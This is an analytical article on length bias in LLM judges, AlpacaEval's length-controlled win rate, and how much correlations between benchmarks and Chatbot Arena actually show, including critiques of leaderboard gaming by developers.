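Recent LLM judges still often prefer longer texts, but the effect of length is hard to isolate. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four LLMs compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. The longer summary won 74% of the pairs with a clear verdict. When they made the summaries nearly equal in length, the longer one still won 57%, although the winner was on average only about one word longer than the loser. One word seems unlikely to have made the difference, so the longer summaries may also have been better in some other way. The study had no human labels to check this.

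On balance, people prefer longer answers when the task calls for more content, and LLM judges also favor them. Several judges also favor answers that are padded. There is weaker evidence that AlpacaEval's crowd workers preferred longer answers because they were in a hurry, though hurrying probably made them less attentive to errors.

Even a real human preference for length can mislead a leaderboard, because developers can train systems to write more. In AlpacaFarm, training a model on people's preferences raised its average answer length from 278 characters to more than 600 at some stages. Dubois, Li and colleagues also asked their models who made Berlin. Before preference training, the model replied in one sentence that the German people had. A version trained on LLM preferences wrote a long history that included invented tribes and a Roman city called "Berlinium". The researchers could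 not tell whether the training had improved accuracy.

AlpacaEval's human labels also cover much shorter answers than the ones its judge now compares. AlpacaFarm limited answers to 300 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and most systems' answers averaged between 280 and 700 characters. The baseline answers in version 2 average 2,049 characters. People who prefer a 500-character answer to a 300-character one may not prefer a 2,500-character answer to a 2,000-character one.

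Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues write that the original developers did not correct for length because people had shown similar biases. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, systems could exploit the judge's preference for longer answers in ways that would probably not have worked on people. In March 2024, the developers made a length-corrected win rate the default.

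## How does the length-controlled win rate work, and does it remove length bias?

The length-controlled win rate estimates how often AlpacaEval's judge would prefer a system's answers if they were as long as the baseline's. It makes the ranking much less sensitive to length but doesn't remove length bias entirely. It can also remove credit for useful content along with credit for length.

### Why AlpacaEval needed a correction

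A one-line prompt could move a system up or down the old leaderboard. Dubois and colleagues, who developed the correction, asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer AlpacaEval's instructions once as concisely as possible and once in as much detail as possible. Its normal answers are the baseline, so they score 50% by definition. The concise answers had a win rate of 22.9%, and the detailed ones 64.3%. Asking for detail also raised Claude 2.1 from 15.7% to 24.4%, above all three leaderboard entries for GPT-4.

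Some open models had climbed the leaderboard with long answers. In March 2024, an entry built on the small model Mistral had a raw win rate of 34.9%, ahead of Claude 3 Opus at 29.0%. Its answers averaged 2,616 characters, nearly twice the length of Claude's. Dubois and colleagues say their results are consistent with the hypothesis that open models had exploited the judge's preference for length, because their developers may have been optimising for AlpacaEval. Length can predict people's preferences fairly well until developers start to optimise for it.

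### The regression, term by term

The correction uses logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. For each instruction x, the regression predicts the probability that the judge prefers system m to baseline b:

P(m beats b on x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

z = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m × tanh(d / σ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x

- *System*: θ_m − θ_b is the strength of the system relative to the baseline. With this term alone, the formula would be the Bradley-Terry model that Chatbot Arena uses.
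- *Length*: d is the length of the system's answer minus the length of the baseline's, σ is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ_m is the strength of the link between length and the judge's verdicts for this system. The function tanh flattens out at −1 and 1, so the first few hundred extra characters matter more than the next few hundred.
- *Instruction*: γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and ψ_m − ψ_b is the extent to which the system's chance of winning depends on that difficulty.

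Take an invented system with a system term of −0.4, a length coefficient of 0.8 and no instruction term. If its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.8 × tanh(1) = 0.61. That makes z = 0.21, and the predicted win rate is 55%. To correct for length, one sets the length difference to zero. Only the −0.4 remains, and the win rate falls to 40%. Other length differences give these predictions:

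| Length difference, in standard deviations | Length term | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.61 | 27% |
| 0 | 0 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 55% |
| 2 | 0.77 | 59% |
| 3 | 0.80 | 60% |

The correction removes the length term but keeps the instruction term. Suppose the instruction term adds 0.5 to z on half of the instructions and subtracts 0.5 on the other half. The corrected predictions are then 52% and 29%, and the system's length-controlled win rate is their average, 41%. AlpacaEval averages the corrected predictions for all 805 instructions.

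The fitting has two stages. The first runs a regression on all systems together to estimate the difficulty of each instruction, with ψ_m − ψ_b fixed at 1. The second keeps those difficulties and finds, for each system separately, the values of θ, φ and ψ that best predict the judge's verdicts, so adding a system doesn't change the scores of older ones. With 128 systems, there are about 103,000 verdicts for 1,189 parameters, which is plenty overall, but each system's length coefficient depends mainly on its own 805 verdicts.

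The result still behaves like a win rate. The baseline gets 50% against itself, and if a system gets 40% against the baseline, the baseline gets 60% against the system. The formula can also predict the win rate between any two systems on the leaderboard. Claude 3 Opus has a corrected rate of 40.4% and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 has 30.2%, so the formula without its instruction term predicts that Claude would win about 61% of comparisons between them. This prediction is based on each system's comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, and judging Claude's and GPT-4's answers side by side may give a different result.

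### How much the correction changes

Dubois and colleagues repeated the test with the concise and detailed prompts on six systems:

| System | Concise: raw | Concise: corrected | Normal: raw | Normal: corrected | Detailed: raw | Detailed: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |
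| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 15.8% | 9.2% | 19.3% | 12.8% | 22.0% |
| Alpaca-7B | 2.0% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 5.9% | 2.9% | 6.8% |

If the prompts changed only the length of GPT-4 Turbo's answers, a perfect correction would give 50% in all three cases. The actual correction restores 19 of the 27 points that the concise answers lost and removes 13 of the 14 that the detailed answers gained.

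The correction narrows the gap between concise and detailed answers most for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral. For the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the gap shrinks only from 13.8 points to 12.2, and for GPT-3.5 it grows from 5.4 to 6.2. Gaps in points understate the improvement, because the correction also raises these systems' win rates. GPT-4's detailed answers had 2.5 times the win rate of its concise ones before the correction and 1.6 times afterwards. Even after the correction, a prompt can change the order of systems. GPT-4 is 11 points ahead of GPT-3.5 when both answer normally, but slightly behind when GPT-4 is told to be concise and GPT-3.5 to be detailed.

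The remaining gap isn't necessarily bias, since the concise answers may have left out something useful.

The correction also rearranged the leaderboard, mostly in favour of proprietary models with short answers:

| System | Average length in characters | Raw win rate | Corrected win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | up 5 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | up 20 |
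| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | down 8 |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% | down 8 |
| Guanaco-13B | 1,774 | 3.5% | 3.0% | down 12 |

Length control moved the June 2023 version of GPT-4 from less than half the Snorkel entry's win rate to slightly above it. Guanaco-13B lost half a point even though its answers were shorter on average than the baseline's 2,049 characters. The correction is therefore not a fixed penalty per character, and readers can't calculate a corrected rate from a raw rate and an average length.

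The corrected rate also depends on the judge. The same version of GPT-4 got 30.2% when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, 20.5% with Claude 3 Opus and 34.3% with Mistral Large, although all three judges ranked the five tested systems in the same order.

### Simpler corrections and an attempt to cheat

Users of AlpacaEval had suggested two simpler methods. The *length-balanced* win rate averages two win rates, one for instructions where the system's answer is longer than the baseline's and one for those where it is shorter. Suppose a system wins 50% of the 700 comparisons in which its answer is longer and 20% of the 105 in which it is shorter. Its raw win rate is 46%, and its length-balanced rate is 35%. If only five of its answers were shorter, those five would count for half of the length-balanced rate.

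The *length-normalised* win rate divides the raw rate by a function of the average difference in length. It is easy to calculate, but two systems' win rates against each other may not add up to 100%.

Dubois and colleagues compared the methods in two ways. They measured how much a system's score varied across the three prompts, using the standard deviation divided by the mean. They also tried to game the scores by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long.

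| Method | Variation across the three prompts | Points gained by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 15% | 40.8 |

(AlpacaEval's documentation gives the improvement in variation as 21% to 6%.)

The length-controlled rate was the least sensitive to the prompt and raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The length-normalised rate was harder to cheat.

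The cheating worked because nearly all of the very short answers lost while the full-length ones did well, which gives the regression a very large length coefficient. With the length difference set to zero, the formula then predicts good results even on instructions where the system wrote almost nothing. A simple version of the correction raised the truncated answers' win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. The published version therefore penalises large length coefficients, so that the system term explains as much of the poor performance as possible. This reduced the rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure. According to Dubois and colleagues, the penalty has almost no effect on the scores of legitimate entries.

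Nobody would use a chatbot that answers in a few characters, but a system that gives full answers on subjects it handles well and brief ones on others could benefit in the same way, even if its developers didn't intend to cheat.

### Is it really an estimate of what equal length would do?

Dubois and colleagues present the corrected rate as a causal estimate of how often the judge would prefer the system if its answers were as long as the baseline's. In their account, a system affects the verdict directly, through the quality of its answers, and indirectly, through their length. Statisticians call length a *mediator* here, and the effect of the system with length held fixed is the *controlled direct effect*. Estimating it from ordinary leaderboard data requires strong assumptions.

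One is that length and quality are separate. Hu and colleagues divide an answer's appeal into "desirability", which doesn't depend on length, and "information mass", which does. According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), they found that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. If so, the length coefficient partly measures the value of that information, and the correction removes that value along with the bias. In the invented case above, suppose that half of the length coefficient of 0.8 comes from the judge's bias and half from useful content. Correcting for bias alone would lower the win rate from 55% to 48%, not to 40%.

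A related problem is *mediator-outcome confounding*, in which a third factor affects both the mediator and the result. This can bias estimates of both direct and indirect effects, according to *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025), a test of how well LLMs handle statistical pitfalls. Knowledge of the subject could be such a factor here. A system may write longer and more accurate answers about history than about chemistry. The judge prefers the history answers for their accuracy, but they are also longer, so the estimated length coefficient is too high. The correction then overrates systems that write less than the baseline and underrates those that write more. The instruction term helps only if the same subjects are difficult for the baseline.

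D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) also object, in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, that AlpacaEval doesn't check whether a system has given both long and short answers, a condition statisticians call *positivity*. Learning how length affects a system's win rate requires both.

The correction can fail when a system's answers are always much longer than the baseline's. Suppose they are always three to five standard deviations longer. Then tanh is always between 0.995 and 1, so the length term is practically a constant. A system term of 0.2 with a length coefficient of 0 predicts a win rate of 55%, and so does a system term of −0.6 with a length coefficient of 0.8. Both fit the verdicts about equally well, but the corrected rate is 55% in the first case and 35% in the second. Because of the penalty on large length coefficients, the regression's estimate will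 be closer to the first, and the system will keep most of its advantage from length.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspect that this happened in their own experiments. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct further in 20 different ways. One version, trained to imitate GPT-4 Turbo's answers, wrote 1,883 more characters per answer than the original model. Its length-controlled win rate rose by 7.0 points, the second-largest gain of the 20. On MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of questions with known answers, its best scores beat the original model's by only 2.5 points on one set of questions and 5.1 on another.

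This is suggestive at most. MixEval-Hard and AlpacaEval measure different abilities, and the gain of 5.1 points was close to the best result on that set, 6.0. Another version wrote over 12,000 extra characters per answer, and its corrected win rate fell by 22 points, so great length alone does not guarantee a good score. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues sensibly propose obtaining the missing data by prompting each system for shorter and longer answers.

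Even a perfect estimate of which system would win if answers were as long as the baseline's may not be useful to users. The baseline's length is no more correct than any other, and a person who asks for a one-line definition doesn't care which system would be better at 2,000 characters. Correcting for length also doesn't protect a leaderboard from other tricks, and answers with no useful content have achieved high length-controlled win rates.

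### Other ways to deal with length

Chatbot Arena's *style control* also adds length to a regression, together with formatting such as headings, lists and bold text. Unlike AlpacaEval, Arena estimates one length coefficient for all systems, from votes on many pairs. A system that always writes long answers is less of a problem there, because other systems' answers help to estimate the effect of length, but the method assumes that extra length helps every system equally. Arena's votes also come from people rather than an LLM. If users like longer answers because they are more useful, style control removes part of what they were voting for.

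WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, uses a simpler rule. If the judge calls one answer slightly better and that answer is longer by more than a set margin, the result becomes a tie. With a margin of 500 characters, a slight win for an answer that is 600 characters longer would become a tie, but a clear win would still count. The rule needs no regression and no assumptions about the rest of a system's answers. But it doesn't correct the result when the judge marks a short answer as clearly worse because of its length, and the choice of margin is somewhat arbitrary.

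*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) uses a regression like AlpacaEval's to measure how much a particular feature of an answer affects the judge. The regression includes the difference in word count, and the result is the change in predicted win rate when the feature is present instead of absent. Lengths stay at their observed values, so the method doesn't have to predict verdicts for answers of a length the system never wrote.

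Another approach is to control the length of the answers themselves. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that the right length is often undefined. For example, a request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences or several pages. The paper proposes putting a word limit in the prompt. For each of 802 AlpacaEval instructions, the limit was the length of the shortest answer from three strong models, and that answer also served as the baseline. Any answer over the limit lost automatically.

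This changed the results considerably. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit on 46% of the instructions and had a win rate of 29.9%, while Llama-3-70B exceeded it on 10% and had a win rate of 38.5%. The test rewards following an instruction about length, which is useful but different from writing a good answer. The judge doesn't see the limit, so it can still favour the longer of two answers that both comply.

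Zarei and colleagues made all their summaries about a tenth as long as the original article. Asking for a word count was not enough, since only 7% to 60% of first drafts came within 10% of the target, depending on the model. So they had a program count the words, tell the model how far off it was and ask for another version, up to 100 times. All but four of the 800 summaries met the target. This process controls only length, and a model may drop useful content to meet the target.

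The judges had little basis for choosing between summaries of equal length. When they had to pick a winner, swapping the order of the two summaries changed which one they preferred in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Most judges tended to favour the summary placed next to the article. Controlling for length can therefore expose position bias, so a study that controls for length should still show each pair in both orders.

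### Do newer judges still favour length?

Several judges released in 2024 and 2025 still favour longer answers to varying degrees, while others do not. There is less evidence about models from late 2026.

In the study by Zarei and colleagues, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was 0.25, and it fell only to 0.16 when the summaries were nearly equal in length. The second figure is hard to attribute to length bias, because those summaries differed so little in length.

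The padded answers in *Judging the Judges* are a better test. Three judges preferred them (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B), while GPT-4o was almost neutral, with a bias score of −0.04. None of the tested remedies, including step-by-step reasoning, a detailed scoring guide and swapping the order of the answers, consistently reduced the preference for length across judges. Changing the form of the verdict may help more. AlpacaEval's developers were surprised that length bias fell when they had the judge answer with a single token and used its probability instead of a plain win or loss.

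Formatting had a larger effect than length in the same study. Given the same content as plain prose and as Markdown with headings and lists, four of the five judges clearly preferred the Markdown version. On a sample of 30 pairs, these four chose it 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. The human sample is tiny, but the gap between the humans and some judges is large. AlpacaEval's correction does not adjust for formatting, although Dubois and colleagues point out that a formatting term could be added to the regression.

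The strongest evidence that length bias has nearly disappeared comes from Norman and colleagues, who found almost no correlation between length and verdict on MT-Bench. Among their 21 judges, some of them released in early 2026, the highest correlation was 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini, and 17 judges were below 0.005. Norman and colleagues conclude that length bias no longer needs to be a main concern with standard prompts for comparing two answers. But they turned off or limited reasoning in models that normally reason before they answer, so the results may not hold for those models in normal use.

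The values are so close to zero that the calculation itself may be responsible. All 21 are within 0.011 of zero, but with 2,391 comparisons, chance alone would typically move a correlation by about 0.02 in either direction. The judges saw the same answers, so the results are not independent, but one would still expect a wider spread.

The most likely explanation is how the calculation combined the two orders in which each judge saw a pair. Suppose answer A is longer than answer B and a judge always picks the longer one. It picks the first answer when A comes first and the second answer when B comes first. If the verdict records the winner's position but the length difference is always A minus B, the two verdicts cancel out and the correlation is zero, even for a judge that chooses only by length. To avoid this, the length difference has to change sign when the answers swap places. Norman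 and colleagues' definition doesn't specify whether it did. Until that is clear, the test with padded answers is better evidence.

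## How much does a 0.98 correlation with Chatbot Arena show?

The 0.98 correlation shows that length-controlled AlpacaEval ranked 38 systems from early 2024 in almost the same order as Chatbot Arena's voters did. It is much weaker evidence that AlpacaEval can identify the better of two similar systems. Two other calculations from 2024, which used fewer systems and other versions of the Arena ranking, found correlations between 0.88 and 0.92 for the same evaluator.

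### Two rankings of 38 systems

Dubois and colleagues ranked the 38 systems on both leaderboards by length-controlled win rate and by Arena rating, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. They preferred Spearman to Pearson because win rates don't rise linearly with ratings. On Arena's scale, a system rated 400 points below its opponent should win 9% of comparisons, one rated 200 points below should win 24%, and an equal one 50%. The first 200 points add 15 percentage points to the win rate and the next 200 add 26, so Pearson would be below 1 even for an evaluator that made no mistakes.

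Raw win rates had a correlation of 0.94 with Arena (0.93 in AlpacaEval's documentation). The two simpler length corrections reached 0.95 and 0.96, and the regression reached 0.98. By Spearman's formula, 0.94 means that the 38 systems were typically about four places from their Arena position, and 0.98 means about two. These are averages, so a single system 13 places out of position would also give 0.98 if all the others were in the right order relative to each other.

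The calculation also leaves out every system without an Arena rating. AlpacaEval's leaderboard had more than 120 entries at the time, so over two-thirds of them were not counted in the 0.98. A later entry, a version of Llama 3 8B trained further with a method called SimPO, had a length-controlled win rate of 44.7%, ahead of the much larger Llama 3 70B at 34.4%. But the larger model did clearly better on the benchmark of real user requests introduced in *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024). The paper lists no Arena rating for the SimPO model, and a system without a rating can't lower the correlation even if AlpacaEval misplaces it.

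### How precise is the figure?

By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.98 across 38 systems has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.96 to 0.99. The correlation of 0.97 between AlpacaEval's first version and crowd workers is much less certain (0.86 to 0.99) because it is based on only nine systems.

For the raw win rate's correlation of 0.94, the interval is about 0.89 to 0.97, which slightly overlaps the one for 0.98. This overlap doesn't settle whether length control helped, because comparing separate intervals is suited to separate samples, and both correlations come from the same 38 systems and the same Arena ranking. If those systems are easy to rank, both correlations rise together. Suppose three different sets of systems gave correlations of 0.99 with length control and 0.96 without, 0.97 and 0.92, and 0.96 and 0.90. The ranges for the two methods overlap, yet the correlation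 is higher with length control every time. Judging whether length control helped therefore requires the uncertainty of the difference between the two correlations.

Dubois and colleagues tested the difference with a bootstrap, which draws many new sets from the original data, with repeats, and recalculates the result for each. The p-value was 0.07 for the comparison with raw win rates and 0.06 for the comparison with MT-Bench, which had results for only 34 Arena systems. Both are slightly above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. When discussing limitations, the researchers write that the correlation "increases significantly", which is too strong by that convention, although an improvement is still the more likely explanation.

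The 38 systems also provide less evidence than 38 independent systems would. AlpacaEval's leaderboard has several versions of GPT-4 and of Claude, and an evaluator that overrates one version will probably overrate the others. A formula that assumes the systems are independent therefore makes the confidence interval too narrow. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by resampling whole model families instead of single models.

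### Weak systems make a ranking easier

Correlations rise when the systems differ more in quality. Suppose people rank six systems from 1 to 6 and an evaluator swaps each pair of neighbours, so that its order is 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5. The Spearman correlation is 0.83. Among the top three systems alone, the order is 2, 1, 3 and the correlation is 0.50. With 38 systems and the same swaps throughout, it is 0.996. The evaluator makes the same kind of mistake in each case, but the longer list has many more easy comparisons, which raise the correlation.

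Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, looked for such effects in the published results of more than 200 models on dozens of benchmarks. For any given number of models, benchmarks agreed less about models adjacent in the ranking than about models picked at random. The top three models almost never matched across benchmarks. Agreement was also erratic when few models were compared. Kendall's tau between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on how many models were included.

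The choice of reference ranking made as much difference. On 20 randomly chosen models, AlpacaEval 2.0's raw win rates had a tau of 0.82 with Chatbot Arena but only 0.57 with MT-Bench, though all three are meant to measure how well a model answers open-ended requests. The choice of coefficient matters too. Perlitz and colleagues fitted a line to their results on which a tau of 0.50 typically goes with a Pearson correlation of 0.64, and a tau of 0.80 with one of 0.90. Researchers have nevertheless used fixed thresholds such as 0.7 or 0.8 for "high" agreement, and in one case used the same threshold for both kinds of correlation.

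Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten randomly chosen models, averaging several benchmarks into one reference, and reporting agreement separately for wide and narrow ranges of quality. They also suggest replacing the fixed threshold with a comparison of how well different benchmarks agree with the reference. Their recommendations on models, reference and metric cut the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10.

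### Tests without a judge also correlate with Arena

A high correlation with Arena is less impressive because tests of a different kind often have one too. In the data of Perlitz and colleagues, MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge, had a tau of 0.76 with Chatbot Arena, not far below AlpacaEval's 0.82. If there were no ties, MMLU put 88% of the pairs of models in the same order as Arena, and AlpacaEval 91%.

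*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) found something similar with maths, coding, reasoning and language tasks that a program marks against known answers. Its scores had a correlation of 0.91 with Arena ratings and 0.88 with Arena-Hard, a benchmark that uses GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Two versions of GPT-4 Turbo did much better on Arena-Hard than on LiveBench, which White and colleagues attribute to the judge's known bias towards models from its own family. Google's Gemini 1.5 models did better on Chatbot Arena than on LiveBench, perhaps because people liked their style.

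These correlations are probably high because strong models are strong at most things. Desai and colleagues tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks for different abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often correlated as strongly as benchmarks for the same ability. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a scoring format correlated more strongly than benchmarks that shared a subject. AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena share a format in which a person or a model picks the better of two answers, and this may account for part of their agreement.

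Length-controlled AlpacaEval had a tau of 0.78 with Chatbot Arena in one 2024 comparison of 20 systems. *Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 tests of maths, reasoning and knowledge on 11 models, and found that each test's average tau with the other tests in its field was between 0.52 and 0.79. Against that range, 0.78 is good but not exceptional, although the 11 models ranged from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, which would have made them easier to rank.

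### Arena-Hard's 98.6%

Arena-Hard's developers advertise "98.6% correlation with human preference rankings", which looks like AlpacaEval's 0.98 with one more digit. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, the developers, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), report two different quantities that both happen to equal 98.6%, a Spearman correlation and a measure they call agreement with confidence.

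Arena-Hard has 500 difficult prompts that an LLM selected from 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. The judge compares each system's answers with those of a baseline, an early GPT-4. Li and colleagues then bootstrap the verdicts to get a 95% interval for each system's score. *Separability* is the share of pairs of systems whose intervals don't overlap. Among the 190 possible pairs of 20 systems, Arena-Hard separated 166 (87.4%), length-controlled AlpacaEval separated 158, and MT-Bench separated only 43.

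Agreement with confidence builds on this by scoring each pair of systems. A pair scores 1 if Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena both separate it and put it in the same order, −1 if they separate it in opposite orders, and 0 if either fails to separate it. Li and colleagues say the final figure is the average over all pairs. But that average could not exceed separability, and the evaluator with 98.6% agreement had a separability of 86.8%. The calculation must leave some pairs out, most likely those that Chatbot Arena itself couldn't separate. The published percentages would fit 142 pairs, in which case 98.6% would be a net score of 140.

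The two measures can differ greatly. MT-Bench had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with Chatbot Arena but an agreement of only 27%. Its average scores were in roughly the right order, but with 160 answers per system, most of the differences were too small to rely on. A developer choosing between two versions of a model would therefore learn little from MT-Bench, despite the 0.90 correlation. Spearman can also fall while agreement stays the same, which happens when an evaluator swaps two systems whose Chatbot Arena scores are too close to separate.

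The 98.6% also depends on the version of the Arena ranking. Arena-Hard had an agreement of 90.9% and a Spearman correlation of 0.932 with the ranking for all English prompts. With the ranking for hard English prompts, which are more like Arena-Hard's own, these rose to 98.6% and 0.967. The correlation reached 0.986 only after Li and colleagues adjusted the human ranking and the judge's scores for length and formatting. AlpacaEval's 0.98 is for 38 systems and an Arena ranking without that adjustment.

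### One evaluator, several correlations

Li and colleagues also recalculated the correlations for AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. They used 20 of the highest-ranked Arena systems that were also on AlpacaEval's leaderboard in April 2024:

| Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All English prompts | 0.932 | 0.919 | 0.899 |
| Hard English prompts, human ranking adjusted for style | 0.949 | 0.881 | 0.907 |

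AlpacaEval's correlation here is 0.92 instead of 0.98, probably largely because the weaker systems are missing. Chance may also have contributed, since the interval for 0.919 on 20 systems is about 0.80 to 0.97. AlpacaEval has a higher correlation than MT-Bench in the first row and a lower one in the second. The human ranking in the second row corrects for length, as AlpacaEval does, which might be expected to raise AlpacaEval's correlation. But that row also changes the prompts, and AlpacaEval's instructions are mostly simple.

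The *Brier score*, another of their measures, reverses the order within the first row. It penalizes an evaluator according to the probabilities it assigns. If an evaluator gives the better system of a pair a 90% chance of being better, the penalty is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, and if it gives that system 10%, the penalty is 0.81. MT-Bench had an average penalty of 0.09 and AlpacaEval 0.11, even though AlpacaEval had the higher Spearman correlation. MT-Bench separates few systems, so it rarely gives the worse system a high chance of being better.

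Changing the judge can affect the correlation more than changing the benchmark. With Arena-Hard's prompts and systems unchanged, the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.95 when Gemini 1.5 Pro was the judge, 0.93 with GPT-4 Turbo, 0.77 with Claude 3 Opus and 0.71 with Llama 3 70B. The prompts matter just as much. Li and colleagues replaced the selected prompts with two random samples of 500 from Chatbot Arena and got correlations of 0.65 and 0.73, compared with 0.95 for the selected prompts under the same conditions.

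Lin and colleagues compared AlpacaEval with Chatbot Arena's ranking for hard English prompts from May 2024. Fourteen systems had all the necessary scores:

| Correlation with Chatbot Arena | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman, 14 systems | 0.960 | 0.924 |
| Kendall's tau, 14 systems | 0.868 | 0.818 |
| Pearson, 14 systems | 0.952 | 0.951 |
| Pearson, top six systems | 0.865 | 0.892 |

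Length control lowers the first two figures, leaves the third almost unchanged and raises the fourth. Lin and colleagues quote the fourth in their abstract, so anyone who reads only the abstract will think this study confirms the improvement found by Dubois and colleagues. The Spearman result suggests the opposite, but it depends on very few systems. Qwen1.5-72B ranks seventh of the 14 on Chatbot Arena but third on length-controlled AlpacaEval, and this one system accounts for almost half of the total squared rank difference. Llama 3 8B ranks sixth on Arena and by raw win rate but ninth after length control. With only 14 systems, neither result is strong evidence about length control.

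Correlations over the top six systems are even less stable. Llama 3 8B has the sixth-highest Arena rating, 1144, just one point above Qwen1.5-72B. Adding Qwen1.5-72B as a seventh system lowers length-controlled AlpacaEval's Pearson correlation from 0.89 to 0.79 and its Spearman correlation from 0.94 to 0.61.

WildBench's pairwise score had a correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena, the same as AlpacaEval's. But this is a Pearson correlation on those top six systems, with an interval of about 0.86 to 1.00. Lin and colleagues also tried several length margins for their rule on ties and recommended 500 characters because it gave the highest correlation with human judgements. Choosing a setting this way somewhat inflates the correlation, since part of the gain may be due to chance. Dubois and colleagues likewise tried several formulas for the length-normalised win rate and reported the best one.

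### Is Chatbot Arena a sound standard?

Dubois and colleagues call Chatbot Arena a "silver standard". They used it because it was the largest public source of human judgements, but they acknowledge that its users may pay more attention to surface features than to accuracy. Chiang and colleagues' comparison with experts supports this concern, since voters missed factual errors that the experts caught. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that leaderboards like this one measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions.

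Style also affects the votes. Of the features Li and colleagues adjusted for, answer length had the most influence, ahead of headings, bold text and lists. An evaluator can therefore agree with Arena partly because it favors the same styles as the voters. The rise from 0.94 to 0.98 suggests that AlpacaEval's judge had rewarded length differently from the voters, probably more, but it doesn't show that the voters were indifferent to length.

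Arena's ranking is also uncertain. In April 2024, its votes separated 85.8% of the pairs among Li and colleagues' 20 systems, leaving about 27 pairs undecided. Even an evaluator that predicted voters' preferences perfectly would not reliably reproduce Arena's order for those pairs.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) made a more serious criticism in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which examined 2 million battles and 243 models. They found that some companies could test many versions of a model on Arena in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. To show the effect, Singh and colleagues secretly entered two identical copies of their own model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies got ratings of 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

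That gap is small, equivalent to winning 52% of comparisons, and well within each rating's margin of error of about 20 points. But a company that picks its best result benefits from random error. If it entered ten identical copies with errors of that size, the highest rating would be about 16 points too high on average. The gain is larger if the versions differ, because the company can pick the one that voters like most. Two versions of a larger Aya model were 38 points apart, with nine models between them. Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect, but their paper gives the gain as roughly 100 points for 10 versions in one place and roughly 50 points for 20 in another, so neither figure is reliable.

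The same study found that Arena showed some companies' models much more often than others'. OpenAI's models received an estimated 20.4% of the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. On their busiest days, single models from OpenAI and Google appeared in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for the startup Reka. These daily maximums probably overstate the usual gap, because a new model needs many votes quickly. Arena's operators had committed to consistent sampling in a policy published in December 2024.

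Extra battles make a model's Bradley-Terry rating more precise but don't raise it. They help developers by providing data for training. Singh and colleagues trained models on mixtures with increasing shares of Arena data, and the win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when it made up 70% of the mixture. Performance on other tasks improved little. This is good evidence that developers can train for Arena's kind of prompt, but an LLM judged the answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement Arena's voters would have noticed.

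Arena had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though its official list of retired models had only 47. Arena was more likely to remove open models. If it removes older models before newer ones arrive, the two groups have few opponents in common, and their relative ratings become less reliable.

Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they say the study began when one of their models seemed to be shown too rarely. This gives them a stake in the outcome, but the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on their motives. They recommend publishing every score, including those from private tests, and limiting private versions, for example to three at a time.

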